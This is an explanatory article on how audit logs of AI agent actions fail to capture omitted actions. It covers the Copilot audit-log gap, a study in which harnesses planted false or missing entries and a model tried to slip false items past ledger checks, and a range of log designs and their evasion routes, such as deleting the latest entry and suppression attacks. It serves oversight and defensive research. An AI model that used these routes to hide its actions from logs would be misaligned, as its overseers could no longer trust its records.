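Only someone with a second record of the same events can detect actions that were never sent to the log. Witnesses, extra operators and forced inclusion all deal with records already submitted. An AI agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually records the agent's actions and sends those records to the log. If the harness leaves an action out, even an honest log operator has no record of it to publish.

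In July 2025 a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents, could summarise a file without the customer's audit log showing that it had read it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file. It could also happen by chance, and the researcher found it while testing something else. Microsoft fixed the fault in August but told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers, so their earlier logs might be incomplete without their knowing. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) adds that Copilot did write an audit event, but the event lacked the file's name. A test after the fix found that the events included file names.

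### Two histories, one log

The theorem in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* shows why an auditor can't detect unlogged actions by inspecting the log more carefully. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm. In one history, the agent sent emails a and b, both approved. In another, it also sent c, which nobody approved, and left c out of its log. The log lists a and b in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in each. That verdict can't be "supported", because the claim is false in the second history, or "contradicted", because it is true in the first, so it must be "undecidable".

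The signatures are the same in both histories, as is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. These techniques protect the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the agent wrote them, but they don't establish its completeness, meaning that the agent logged everything it did.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- The audited party, which is the agent and the team running it, writes its own records. It may leave an action out but never invents one.
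- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- The audited party could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records that the auditor reads.

The conclusion depends mainly on the last assumption, which fails if every email has to pass through a gateway that records it. The gateway's log can then support the firm's claim. The assumption that the audited party never invents an action favors the firm, but dropping it would only give the auditor more histories to rule out.

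An auditor can refute the firm's statement with a single authenticated email and a complete list of approvals that doesn't cover it. Supporting the statement takes much more, because the auditor needs evidence about every email.

In a constructed example from the same paper, an agent's log lists three emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain verify, but the mail gateway's log lists four from the same account. Comparing the logs reveals an email absent from the agent's log, but not who sent it. The agent may have used an unlogged route, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The verdict on that email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who was responsible.

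### Records that real agents keep

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, for a second record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A language model read a fixed version of each framework's source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor then repeated the audit. Neither model found such a record in any framework. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the harness wrote about itself. The second model disagreed on one framework, to which it gave partial credit. The audit needed public source code, so it left out products such as Claude Code.

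The experiment with 28 planted falsehoods, mentioned at the start, comes from the same study. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding assistant, and made aider write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain inevitably verified in all 28 runs, because the harness computed each hash after determining what to write.

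SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, left material out of its records even though nobody had tampered with them. It accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same with some calls whose arguments it doesn't accept. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had records with missing tool calls. The rejected calls presumably never ran, so no completed action was hidden, but the records would mislead an auditor about what the model had tried to do. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

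### Can a careful reader spot the problem?

Dai and colleagues also tested how much readers could learn from the records alone. They ran five harnesses on 14 short programming tasks, then gave the records to three AI models and a panel of human volunteers. The models correctly named the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code.

Readers were much worse at judging whether a record was intact. The researchers took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. They used only alterations that a strong model couldn't pick out when shown both versions side by side.

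| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

These rates would be of little use if alterations were rare. If one record in 100 were false, then in 10,000 records Claude would flag 49 of the 100 false ones and about 495 genuine ones, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. For Gemini the figure would be 2%.

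Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude did far better on records with added sentences, flagging all 14, while DeepSeek flagged 11, the same number as among the honest records. A missing reply, unlike an added sentence, leaves no text that could clash with the rest of the record.

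The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label those that rested on more than the agent's own words. The share of quotations they labeled this way was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check could justify.

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

The researchers then had a separate process keep its own ledger in two places that the harness couldn't avoid. On the way to the model, it logged every request and reply. In the environment where the agent worked, it logged every program started and every file changed. Two checks compared the ledger with the harness's record:

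1. Look for anything that is in the ledger but not in the record. These items are omissions.
2. Look for anything that is in the record but not in the ledger. These items are additions or changes.

In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed all their comparison rules before 84 new runs. The checks caught 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions. The first check reported gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all of them real gaps that SWE-agent had left. The second check raised no alarms on any of the 84. With the same rules, the checks caught 52 of 56 alterations in runs of two more harnesses and raised no false alarms on 56 unaltered records. Since none of the 140 unaltered records produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 2%.

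An earlier test of the rules caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the output of an agent's last tool call never goes back to the model, so it never appears in the ledger's log of messages. After the researchers extended the exemptions, only one false alarm remained.

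They also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get a false item past the checks. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version allows each ledger item to match only one item in the record. After a one-line repair, this version caught all 50 attempts in a second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

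Logging both messages and programs matters because a harness can deceive the model as well as the auditor. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the ledger of messages contained the same false result as the record. The log of programs also held the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

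The ledger is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it, so the researchers also compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy matched exactly. To avoid detection, someone who rewrote the ledger would have had to alter the provider's copies too.

### Who can keep the second record?

A gateway is the most thorough choice if every action has to pass through it. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes one for AI coding agents, called a broker. The broker writes a numbered, signed record before each permitted operation and another with the result afterwards. If it can't write the first record, it blocks the operation. If it can't write the second, it reports an audit failure, but the operation has already taken effect. It also records the requests it refuses.

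This keeps an agent from acting through the broker without leaving a record, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a company that runs both the agent and the broker. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated tasks. The recorders keep their signing keys in protected hardware. Even so, the paper says that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder within a single organisation. Other organisations have to hold records that would conflict with the recorder's version.

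A company that only uses a model provider's agents doesn't control the provider. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that business customers can retrieve transcripts of agent sessions, including tool calls, from Anthropic's servers. A customer's compliance team could compare the transcripts with the company's own logs. The beta doesn't cover some sessions, including those in Claude Code on the web and those run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The transcripts also wouldn't be an independent record for someone auditing Anthropic itself.

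A service that the agent calls is usually independent of both the agent and its host, but it can observe only its own interactions with them.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or broker | Everything that passes through it | Actions by another route; anything its owner removes |
| Model provider | Messages to and from the model | What the tools did afterwards |
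| Called service | The requests it received and its replies | Everything the agent did elsewhere |

### What a counter reveals

Consecutive numbers make some omissions visible in the log itself. Suppose an agent makes five payments, A to E, and a recorder numbers them as it goes:

```
                             entries in the log          gap?
nothing missing              1:A  2:B  3:C  4:D  5:E     no
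C deleted after numbering    1:A  2:B       4:D  5:E     yes, at 3
C never numbered             1:A  2:B  3:D  4:E          no
C deleted, rest renumbered   1:A  2:B  3:D  4:E          no
E deleted                    1:A  2:B  3:C  4:D          not yet
C logged without its payee   1:A  2:B  3:?  4:D  5:E     no
```

The counter reveals a missing payment only if the recorder numbered it and someone later deleted it without renumbering the rest. Renumbering is risky if an outsider has kept an old entry, because that person can show that the signed "4:D" conflicts with the new "3:D". If the recorder never gave C a number, no such evidence exists. The Copilot fault resembles the last row, because the event was in the log and only its most important detail was missing.

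Deleting the latest entry leaves no gap until the next one arrives, and a hash chain has the same weakness. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes an audit log for AI systems that design genetic sequences, notes that a valid chain is still valid after its end is cut off. The remedy is to store the latest hash and the number of entries elsewhere. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) measured the weakness by deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain detected nine of the ten deletions, missing only that of the last event. The 90% detection rate is misleading because someone who wants to hide an agent's latest action will delete the last event every time. Committing each batch of events to a Merkle tree caught all ten deletions.

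Some databases skip a sequence number when a write fails, so a gap in the numbers does not prove concealment. A recorder can avoid this ambiguity by logging an entry that explains each unused number.

The numbers are more useful when an outsider assigns them. An agent's host can leave an action unnumbered in its own log, but it can't stop a bank from numbering the payments the bank receives. Each channel also needs its own sequence, because a complete sequence from one bank provides no information about payments the agent makes through another.

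### Regular heartbeats

A heartbeat is an entry that a recorder publishes on schedule, even if nothing has happened, so that readers can tell a quiet hour from one in which the recorder was off. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes the heartbeat used by CloudTrail, the service that logs activity in a customer's Amazon cloud account. Every hour, AWS delivers a signed digest that lists that hour's log files with their hashes and links to the previous digest. If there was no activity, AWS still delivers a digest, with an empty list.

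A customer can still turn logging off. CloudTrail then delivers a final digest and produces no more while logging is off. When logging resumes, a new chain of digests starts with no link to the old one. An auditor can therefore see that logging paused but can't find out what happened during the pause. Digests can also be missing for innocent reasons, since a misconfigured storage folder or a service fault can delay them.

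Heartbeats work well with a counter. If the recorder signs a statement at three o'clock that the last entry was number 5, the log will no longer match that statement if someone later deletes payment E. Anyone who wants to hide the latest payment therefore has to act before the next heartbeat. But a recorder that never numbered payment C can sign a heartbeat reporting four payments, and the log will match. A heartbeat from the audited party shows that its recorder was running and what it reported at the time. Showing that the report was complete requires a heartbeat from someone with independent knowledge of the payments.

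### A list of required records, fixed in advance

Counters and heartbeats don't specify which records each action should leave. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, by four employees of Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, proposes listing these records before an assessment begins, along with the event that triggers each one, who must write it and when it is due.

In the paper's main example, an automated system receives a request to disable an account in an organisation's identity service. The list requires four records if the system refuses the request and seven if it forwards the request, the last being the identity service's report of the final result. That report is due at time 30. At time 31 the auditor has the other six records and has searched everywhere the report could be, so the verdict is INCOMPLETE. The report arrives at time 40. At time 41 the verdict becomes COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE,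 but the assessment still shows that the report was late. When the auditor can't establish either verdict, the result is UNKNOWN.

An auditor needs positive evidence that a company refused a request. Missing later records aren't enough, because the company could have carried out the action, deleted the last three records of it, and claimed that it had refused.

If no record of the original request exists, the auditor has no reason to expect any of the seven records, and the paper offers no way to discover hidden requests. In its last example, the auditor has every record for one attempt but no reliable list of all the attempts, so the verdict on the whole set is UNKNOWN. A badly chosen list of expected records can also leave out something important, and the auditor could then find every record on the list and still miss the omission. The paper's cases are constructed, and nobody has yet reported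 how the method performs in a working system.

A simpler list covers AI systems that refuse to produce harmful content. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, requires the system to record each attempt before making any safety decision, then record exactly one outcome: a refusal, a generated result or an error. The number of attempts must therefore equal the number of outcomes, and an attempt without an outcome stands out. Kamimura acknowledges that removing an attempt along with its outcome keeps the totals equal, and that a request the system never logged goes undetected.

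HANSARD adds a statement that the deployer signs and publishes before the agents start work. The statement lists the channels that the recorders cover and the known channels that they don't. After an incident, investigators can use it to tell whether a promised record is missing or nobody promised to keep one.

### Sello: receipts from the service that was called

Sello, the system whose search problem came up earlier, makes the called service the second writer. Figuera describes these steps:

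1. The agent's owner gives it a signed authorization token, which contains the owner's public encryption key and may list the logs to use.
2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service.
3. The service checks the token and carries out the request or refuses it. It then writes a short record of the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. The service encrypts the record so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and submits it to a log.
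5. The owner later searches the log for records linked to the token, checks them and decrypts them.

The agent and its host can't forge a receipt without the service's signing key. They also can't substitute their own encryption key for the owner's, because that would invalidate the signature on the token. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of processing time, not counting the time to send it to the log. A service can answer the agent before submitting the receipt, so the agent doesn't have to wait for logging, but a crash between the two steps could lose the receipt.

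Figuera acknowledges that if the agent acts without calling a participating service, it leaves no receipt, and the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. Figuera calls this the suppression attack. A service can also collude with the agent's host and sign a false receipt. An action that involves several services should produce several receipts, so a lone receipt might look suspicious, but Figuera offers this only as an informal safeguard. Sello assumes that at least one of the services is honest.

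Figuera has only sketched a defence against suppression, called a heartbeat. The token would name certain services that must send the owner a signed message every few seconds, whether or not the agent had called them. The services would also need a direct route to the owner, because the agent's host might block the messages. At best, this would reveal an interruption, because a heartbeat from one service gives no information about calls to another.

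The most immediate obstacle is that no services issued Sello receipts when Figuera wrote in May 2026. Services have little reason to do the extra work. Figuera suggests that a law could require receipts, that customers might pay more for services that issue them, or that payment systems might settle transactions only for those services. Tying receipts to payment seems the most promising because it resembles the browser rule that made Certificate Transparency work, but it would leave out services that agents can use for free.

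### The bank as second writer

In the invented payment example, the bank can expose a payment that the company never submitted to its log. Suppose the log lists 399 payments by the agent in June, numbered without a gap, while the bank's ledger lists 400. Someone who matches the two lists by date, amount and destination account will find that the misdirected payment appears only in the bank's ledger.

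Comparing the totals would miss a substituted entry. The company could log a correct payment to the supplier in place of the one that went wrong, and the bank's list and the company's log would then both have 400 entries. Matching the entries in both directions would find one payment that appears only at the bank and another that appears only in the company's log.

If the client's employees use the same account as the agent, the bank's record may not show who made a payment, and the company can say that a person did, as with the fourth email in the gateway example. The bank can prevent this dispute by giving the agent its own login and recording which login was used for each payment. The insurer also needs the supplier's invoice, to see that the payment went to the wrong account. Before the period begins, the parties should agree on a list of every bank account the agent can use. Without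 that list, the insurer may miss mistakes recorded in another bank's ledger.

Sello would produce a signed receipt for each payment, but the insurer would not necessarily be able to read it. If the client is the agent's owner, only the client can decrypt the receipts, and it may prefer not to disclose the mistake. Figuera proposes that a regulator could be a second recipient with its own key. An insurer could ask for the same arrangement as a condition of cover. The token should also name a log that the company doesn't run, since the company could otherwise refuse the bank's receipt.

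A monthly statement would be simpler. With the client's consent, the bank would send the insurer a signed list of the agent's June payments by 1 July, even if the agent had made none. The statement would be both a heartbeat and one of the required records. If it didn't arrive, the insurer could treat the June records as incomplete and postpone the quote without proving that anyone had hidden anything.

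The bank statement would cover only payments. If the agent had emailed the client's account details to a stranger, the bank would have no record of it, and the insurer would need the mail gateway's log.

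## Do the proposed logs of AI agent actions guard against omission?

Most of the proposed logs protect the records they receive but do little about records that never arrive. In Certificate Transparency, parties outside the log help guard against omission. Browsers reject certificates without receipts, so a CA has to log a certificate before anyone can use it. Every visitor to the website then gets a copy of the receipts, and most visitors have no tie to the CA or the log operator. Some CAs, including DigiCert and Sectigo, run their own logs, but browsers require receipts from two different operators, so a CA can't rely on its own log alone.

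Agent logs mostly lack these safeguards. A bank makes an agent's payment whether or not anyone has logged it. If a design has receipts, they usually go to the firm that runs the agent, which has no reason to produce one for an entry it wants hidden. In some designs the same firm also runs the log.

### What a SCITT operator may refuse

Several proposals build on SCITT, the IETF's architecture for logs of signed statements, which became a published standard in June 2026. A log's operator decides which statements to accept under a registration policy. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues leave most of that policy to the operator, who may change it at any time. The operator must at least check each statement's signature, record the policy and the list of trusted issuers in the log, and apply the most recently logged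 version.

This is better than the arrangement for certificates, where an operator can drop a CA from its unsigned list for a day and then restore it. Under SCITT, those two changes would each leave an entry in the log. A refused submitter could show which rules applied at the time, although it still couldn't prove that it had submitted anything.

The operator must also give auditors enough information to repeat its checks on every statement it registered, so an auditor can find an entry that the operator should have refused. The operator has no such duty for statements it refused, so an auditor can't find those it refused wrongly.

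SCITT operators must register a statement before issuing a receipt for it, as the newer certificate logs do. But the standard sets no time limit for registering the statement or sending the receipt, so a submitter that has waited a week can't accuse the operator of missing a deadline.

The standard also lets an operator remove entries if someone steals the key that signs its receipts. The operator can roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key. That is reasonable after a real theft, but outsiders may have no way to check whether or when a theft happened. An operator that dates a theft to Monday could drop everything it has logged since then. A submitter that regretted a statement would then leave it out when honest submitters registered theirs again.

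Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers may submit only some of their statements. To address this, they propose that relying parties reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. This "no entry, no effect" rule can't cover agent actions that need no outsider's approval.

### An independent custodian

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the standard to agents. The draft expired in October 2026 but is one of the more detailed attempts. The firm running the agent signs a record of every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or a credit decision, and sends it to a custodian that runs the log. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Emirdag considers the guarantees void if one organisation runs both the agent and the log, so the company in the misdirected payment example would not be allowed to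 operate its own log.

The records for each agent form a numbered hash chain, and the custodian rejects any record that doesn't follow the previous one. Emirdag treats a gap in the numbers as evidence of suppression, but a payment that the firm never numbers leaves no gap. If the custodian instead numbers records as they arrive, which the draft allows, a record that never arrives leaves no gap either. The firm also chooses each agent's identifier, and each identifier has its own chain, so an auditor who doesn't know an identifier exists won't ask for its chain.

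The draft has a time limit, though it binds the submitter. The custodian must reject a record that the firm captured more than 300 seconds before submitting it. This is meant to stop firms from composing records long after the event, but it could cause trouble during an outage:

```
11:59   custodian's server stops responding
12:00   agent makes a payment; firm captures record 41
12:10   server returns
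        firm submits record 41    rejected: captured 600 seconds ago
        firm submits record 42    rejected: the next number should be 41
```

Read literally, the rules prevent the chain from continuing. The firm can resume it by giving record 41 a new capture time, because the draft doesn't limit the time between an action and its capture. It can also sign record 42 again as number 41, which leaves the payment out of the chain without a gap in the numbering. A custodian could deliberately keep a record out by not responding for five minutes and then citing the rule.

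The custodian must return an error when it rejects a record, and the error should name the requirement that the record failed. That would help an honest firm fix a mistake. But the draft doesn't require the custodian to sign the error, so it is no better as evidence than a certificate log's error message.

The custodian gives its receipts to the firm. The chain is meant for auditors, regulators and insurers, but they need permission to see it, and with so few readers a split view would be harder to notice. Emirdag concedes that a firm and its custodian could together suppress or invent records without being detected by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts. The draft calls this the "fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". The risk seems greater if the firm pays the custodian's fees and can switch to another custodian.

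Every record has a list for references from outside systems, such as a bank's payment number. An insurer with those numbers could quickly match the log against the bank's ledger, but the firm may leave the list empty.

### Refusals and capsules

Kamimura's scheme for AI systems that refuse to produce harmful content also uses SCITT. It pairs each attempted request with one outcome, and the AI provider submits the records and keeps the receipts. Kamimura sets no deadline for registering records, but suggests registering them daily for voluntary use, within minutes for regulated systems and within seconds where the stakes are highest. The scheme also sets no firm deadline for recording an outcome. A missing outcome may mean that the provider hid the result or that a person is still reviewing the request, and there is no date after which an auditor can rule out a pending review.

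The earlier version stated that recording attempts before any safety check "prevents" selective logging, but the October 2026 revision says only that an attempt without an outcome is visible if the provider registered the attempt. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records in a proceeding.

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) gives each action one of five results: executed, blocked, denied, errored or timed out. It also separates requests the agent sent from results somebody observed. An auditor could then tell an instruction to pay from a completed payment, but only if the agent's operator submitted the record.

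### When the firm keeps its own log

*Agent Flight Recorder* proposes a log without a custodian, in which the firm keeps the log, groups events into batches and writes a 32-byte hash for each batch to a public blockchain. Anyone with an event and its proof can check the event against that hash, without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. On a rollup, the estimated cost for 100,000 events is $2.30 in batches of 100, or $22.95 in batches of ten.

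Smaller batches leave less time for tampering, because someone who controls the host can rewrite events until the batch closes. At one event a second, a batch of 100 stays open for 100 seconds, but real agents may take much longer. The paper's five recorded runs of a coding agent contained 38 events, so filling a batch of 100 would take about 13 such runs. If the recorder publishes only full batches, the record of a short task could stay open to rewriting long after the agent has finished.

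The designers explicitly say that they do not aim for completeness. Leaving out an event before its batch closes does not break the chain of published hashes, although a missing batch does. The designers also acknowledge that an operator may delay publishing a hash, and that somebody must be watching to notice. They suggest running the recording gateway in protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make it harder for a firm to switch off recording unnoticed, though an agent might still bypass the gateway.

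The firm can easily withhold events in this design because the blockchain doesn't store them. A reader has to get an event and its proof from the firm, or from a store the firm has agreed to maintain. The blockchain prevents the firm from recording two versions of a batch under one recorder identity, because only the earlier hash counts. But the firm tells readers which identity to look up, and it could give the insurer a different one from everybody else. The paper proposes using a signed manifest to tell readers the identity, and they would have to compare manifests to detect this, much as they now compare tree heads.

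### A log on the owner's own computer

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log called PunkGo that protects a computer's owner against the agents running on it. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks it against the agent's permissions and a budget of "energy" points. PunkGo then adds the entry and returns a receipt, all in about 1.3 milliseconds, so the agent never holds a promise for an entry that hasn't been added yet.

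Zhang lists completeness among PunkGo's guarantees, but defines it as recording every action that passes both checks. In one test, agents submitted 20 actions, five of which exceeded the agents' permissions, and the log contained only the other 15. An owner who wants to know what an agent tried to do would probably be most interested in the five missing actions. Zhang presents omitting rejected actions as a deliberate trade-off and notes that PunkGo could also log them as an optional extension.

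PunkGo doesn't carry out the actions, which creates a worse problem. An agent runs a program first and reports it afterwards, so if PunkGo rejects the report, the program has run but the log has no entry for it. PunkGo deducts 25 points for running a program plus one for every 256 bytes of output, so a program with a megabyte of output uses 4,121. An agent with 4,000 points left could run that program but couldn't log it if it reported the output size honestly. PunkGo's check therefore limits only what the agent can record, so the owner needs another program to limit what the agent can do.

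PunkGo also offers little protection against the owner. Someone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. PunkGo does not yet publish tree heads anywhere else. Zhang excludes this attack because the log is meant for the owner's benefit, but a company that wanted to hide a payment from its insurer would be the owner.

### Leaving evidence with the services

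*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) comes closest to giving evidence to outside parties. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's login keys in secure hardware. When the agent wants to call a service, the authenticator checks that a person has authorised that kind of action, then signs or refuses the request and records the decision either way. Each signed request also carries the latest hash from the chain of records.

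Suppose the agent calls a bank, a shop and then the bank again. Each call gives the service a hash that depends on all the earlier records. If the firm later deletes the record of the shop purchase and rebuilds the chain, the new chain won't match the hash the bank received in the second call. The bank doesn't need to know about the purchase to hold this evidence.

The bank would still have to keep the hash and give it to an auditor. Ganesan's list of what a service should check before accepting a request includes the signature, the counter and the person's authorisation, but not the chain or a receipt from a log. The authenticator sends its hashes to a SCITT log only "periodically", with no stated interval. A broken chain is grounds for revoking the agent's credential, which is a real sanction if anyone finds the break.

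An agent that has another way to log in, such as an old access token left on the disk, can act without the authenticator. Actions that need no login, such as editing a local file, enter the log only if the agent's own harness reports them, and the log labels them as reported by the harness. An administrator can also stop the program. Ganesan argues that this would leave a provable gap, but excludes attackers with administrator rights from the security analysis. Nobody has yet built a full version of the system.

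The design does give each agent its own credential, which would settle any dispute over whether the agent or a person made the misdirected payment.

### How the designs compare

The designs differ most in who runs the log and who is left holding evidence:

| Design | Log operator | Who submits | Deadline for inclusion | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Several organisations | Anyone | Usually 24 hours or one minute | CAs, websites and their visitors |
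| Emirdag | Independent custodian | Firm running the agent | None for the custodian | The firm |
| Kamimura | Any SCITT operator | AI provider | None | The provider |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Firm running the agent | The firm's recorder | None | The firm; the blockchain has only hashes |
| Ganesan | Authenticator on the agent's host | The authenticator | None for sending hashes to SCITT | Services that the agent called |
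| Zhang | Owner's computer | The owner's agents | Entry comes before receipt | The agent that submitted |

The four points at which an entry can drop out show similar weaknesses:

| Design | Never submitted | Refused | Late, or lost after acceptance | Withheld from some readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag | Leaves a gap only if the firm had numbered the record | Unsigned error | Receipt follows entry; no time limit | Readers need permission |
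| Kamimura | No trace if attempt and outcome are both missing | Depends on the log's policy | Receipt follows entry; no time limit | Readers must compare tree heads or use several logs |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | No trace | The firm's recorder decides | Firm can rewrite an open batch or delay its hash | Firm can withhold events and proofs |
| Ganesan | No trace if the agent logs in another way | SCITT log may refuse a hash | Services' hashes can expose a later deletion | Services could compare hashes, but no rule makes them |
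| Zhang | No trace if the agent doesn't report | No entry for forbidden or unfunded actions | Entry comes before receipt | Only the owner has a copy |

None of the five lets the bank add its own record of the misdirected payment to the log. SCITT itself would allow this if the operator's policy accepted banks as issuers, but Emirdag's version accepts records only from the firm running the agent. Among the agent logs described so far, only Sello has the called service submit the record, and it had no participating services in May 2026. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests, as future work, a shared log for agents from all vendors, modelled on Certificate Transparency. Such a log would help most if both services and vendors could submit to it.

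### A year of missing entries

Customers of commercial AI assistants mostly depend on the provider's own audit log, and Microsoft's was incomplete for some time. Researcher Zack Korman reported in 2025 that the log was missing file accesses, according to AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*. Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on 17 August.

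Three days earlier, Microsoft had told Korman that it would not issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, according to the heise online report *AI assistant*. The same report says that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described errors in the logging of AI file access at a security conference in August 2024. The fault may therefore have lasted at least a year after he raised it publicly.

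Even customers who heard about it couldn't list what was missing. When StartCom's certificate log lost entries, Cloudflare could check its own receipts, and Ayer found more receipts inside certificates in other logs. Copilot customers had no receipts for the files the assistant read. At best, another system might have recorded the same access.

Disclosure was also much weaker than for certificate logs. DigiCert had to explain its failures on a public mailing list, and Chrome could retire DigiCert's logs. Microsoft's customers had no comparable forum or way to penalize Microsoft, though a large customer could presumably ask for an explanation or threaten to leave.

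### What the law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, after the 2026 amendment this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Zhang cites the original date for high-risk systems, 2 August 2026.

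The requirement concerns what a system can record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. It also doesn't require the provider to protect the log cryptographically against tampering, publish it, or leave a copy with an outsider. Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. A provider that deleted an awkward record in the second month would break that rule, but a regulator who received only the provider's copy might not be able to tell. If a dispute began in the eighth month, the provider might already have been allowed to delete the record. Kamimura suggests keeping refusal records for at least two years in regulated settings.

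An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 12 might not apply to the misdirected payment. The bank has stricter obligations. Emirdag lists DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which requires logs good enough for regulators to reconstruct incidents. The bank's ledger may therefore have more legal protection than the agent's log.

Technical standards could fill some of the gap. The IETF's draft standard on agent identity, AIMS, requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, including the action requested. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that the required fields don't include details such as the recipient. A log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent had made a payment, without recording who received the money.
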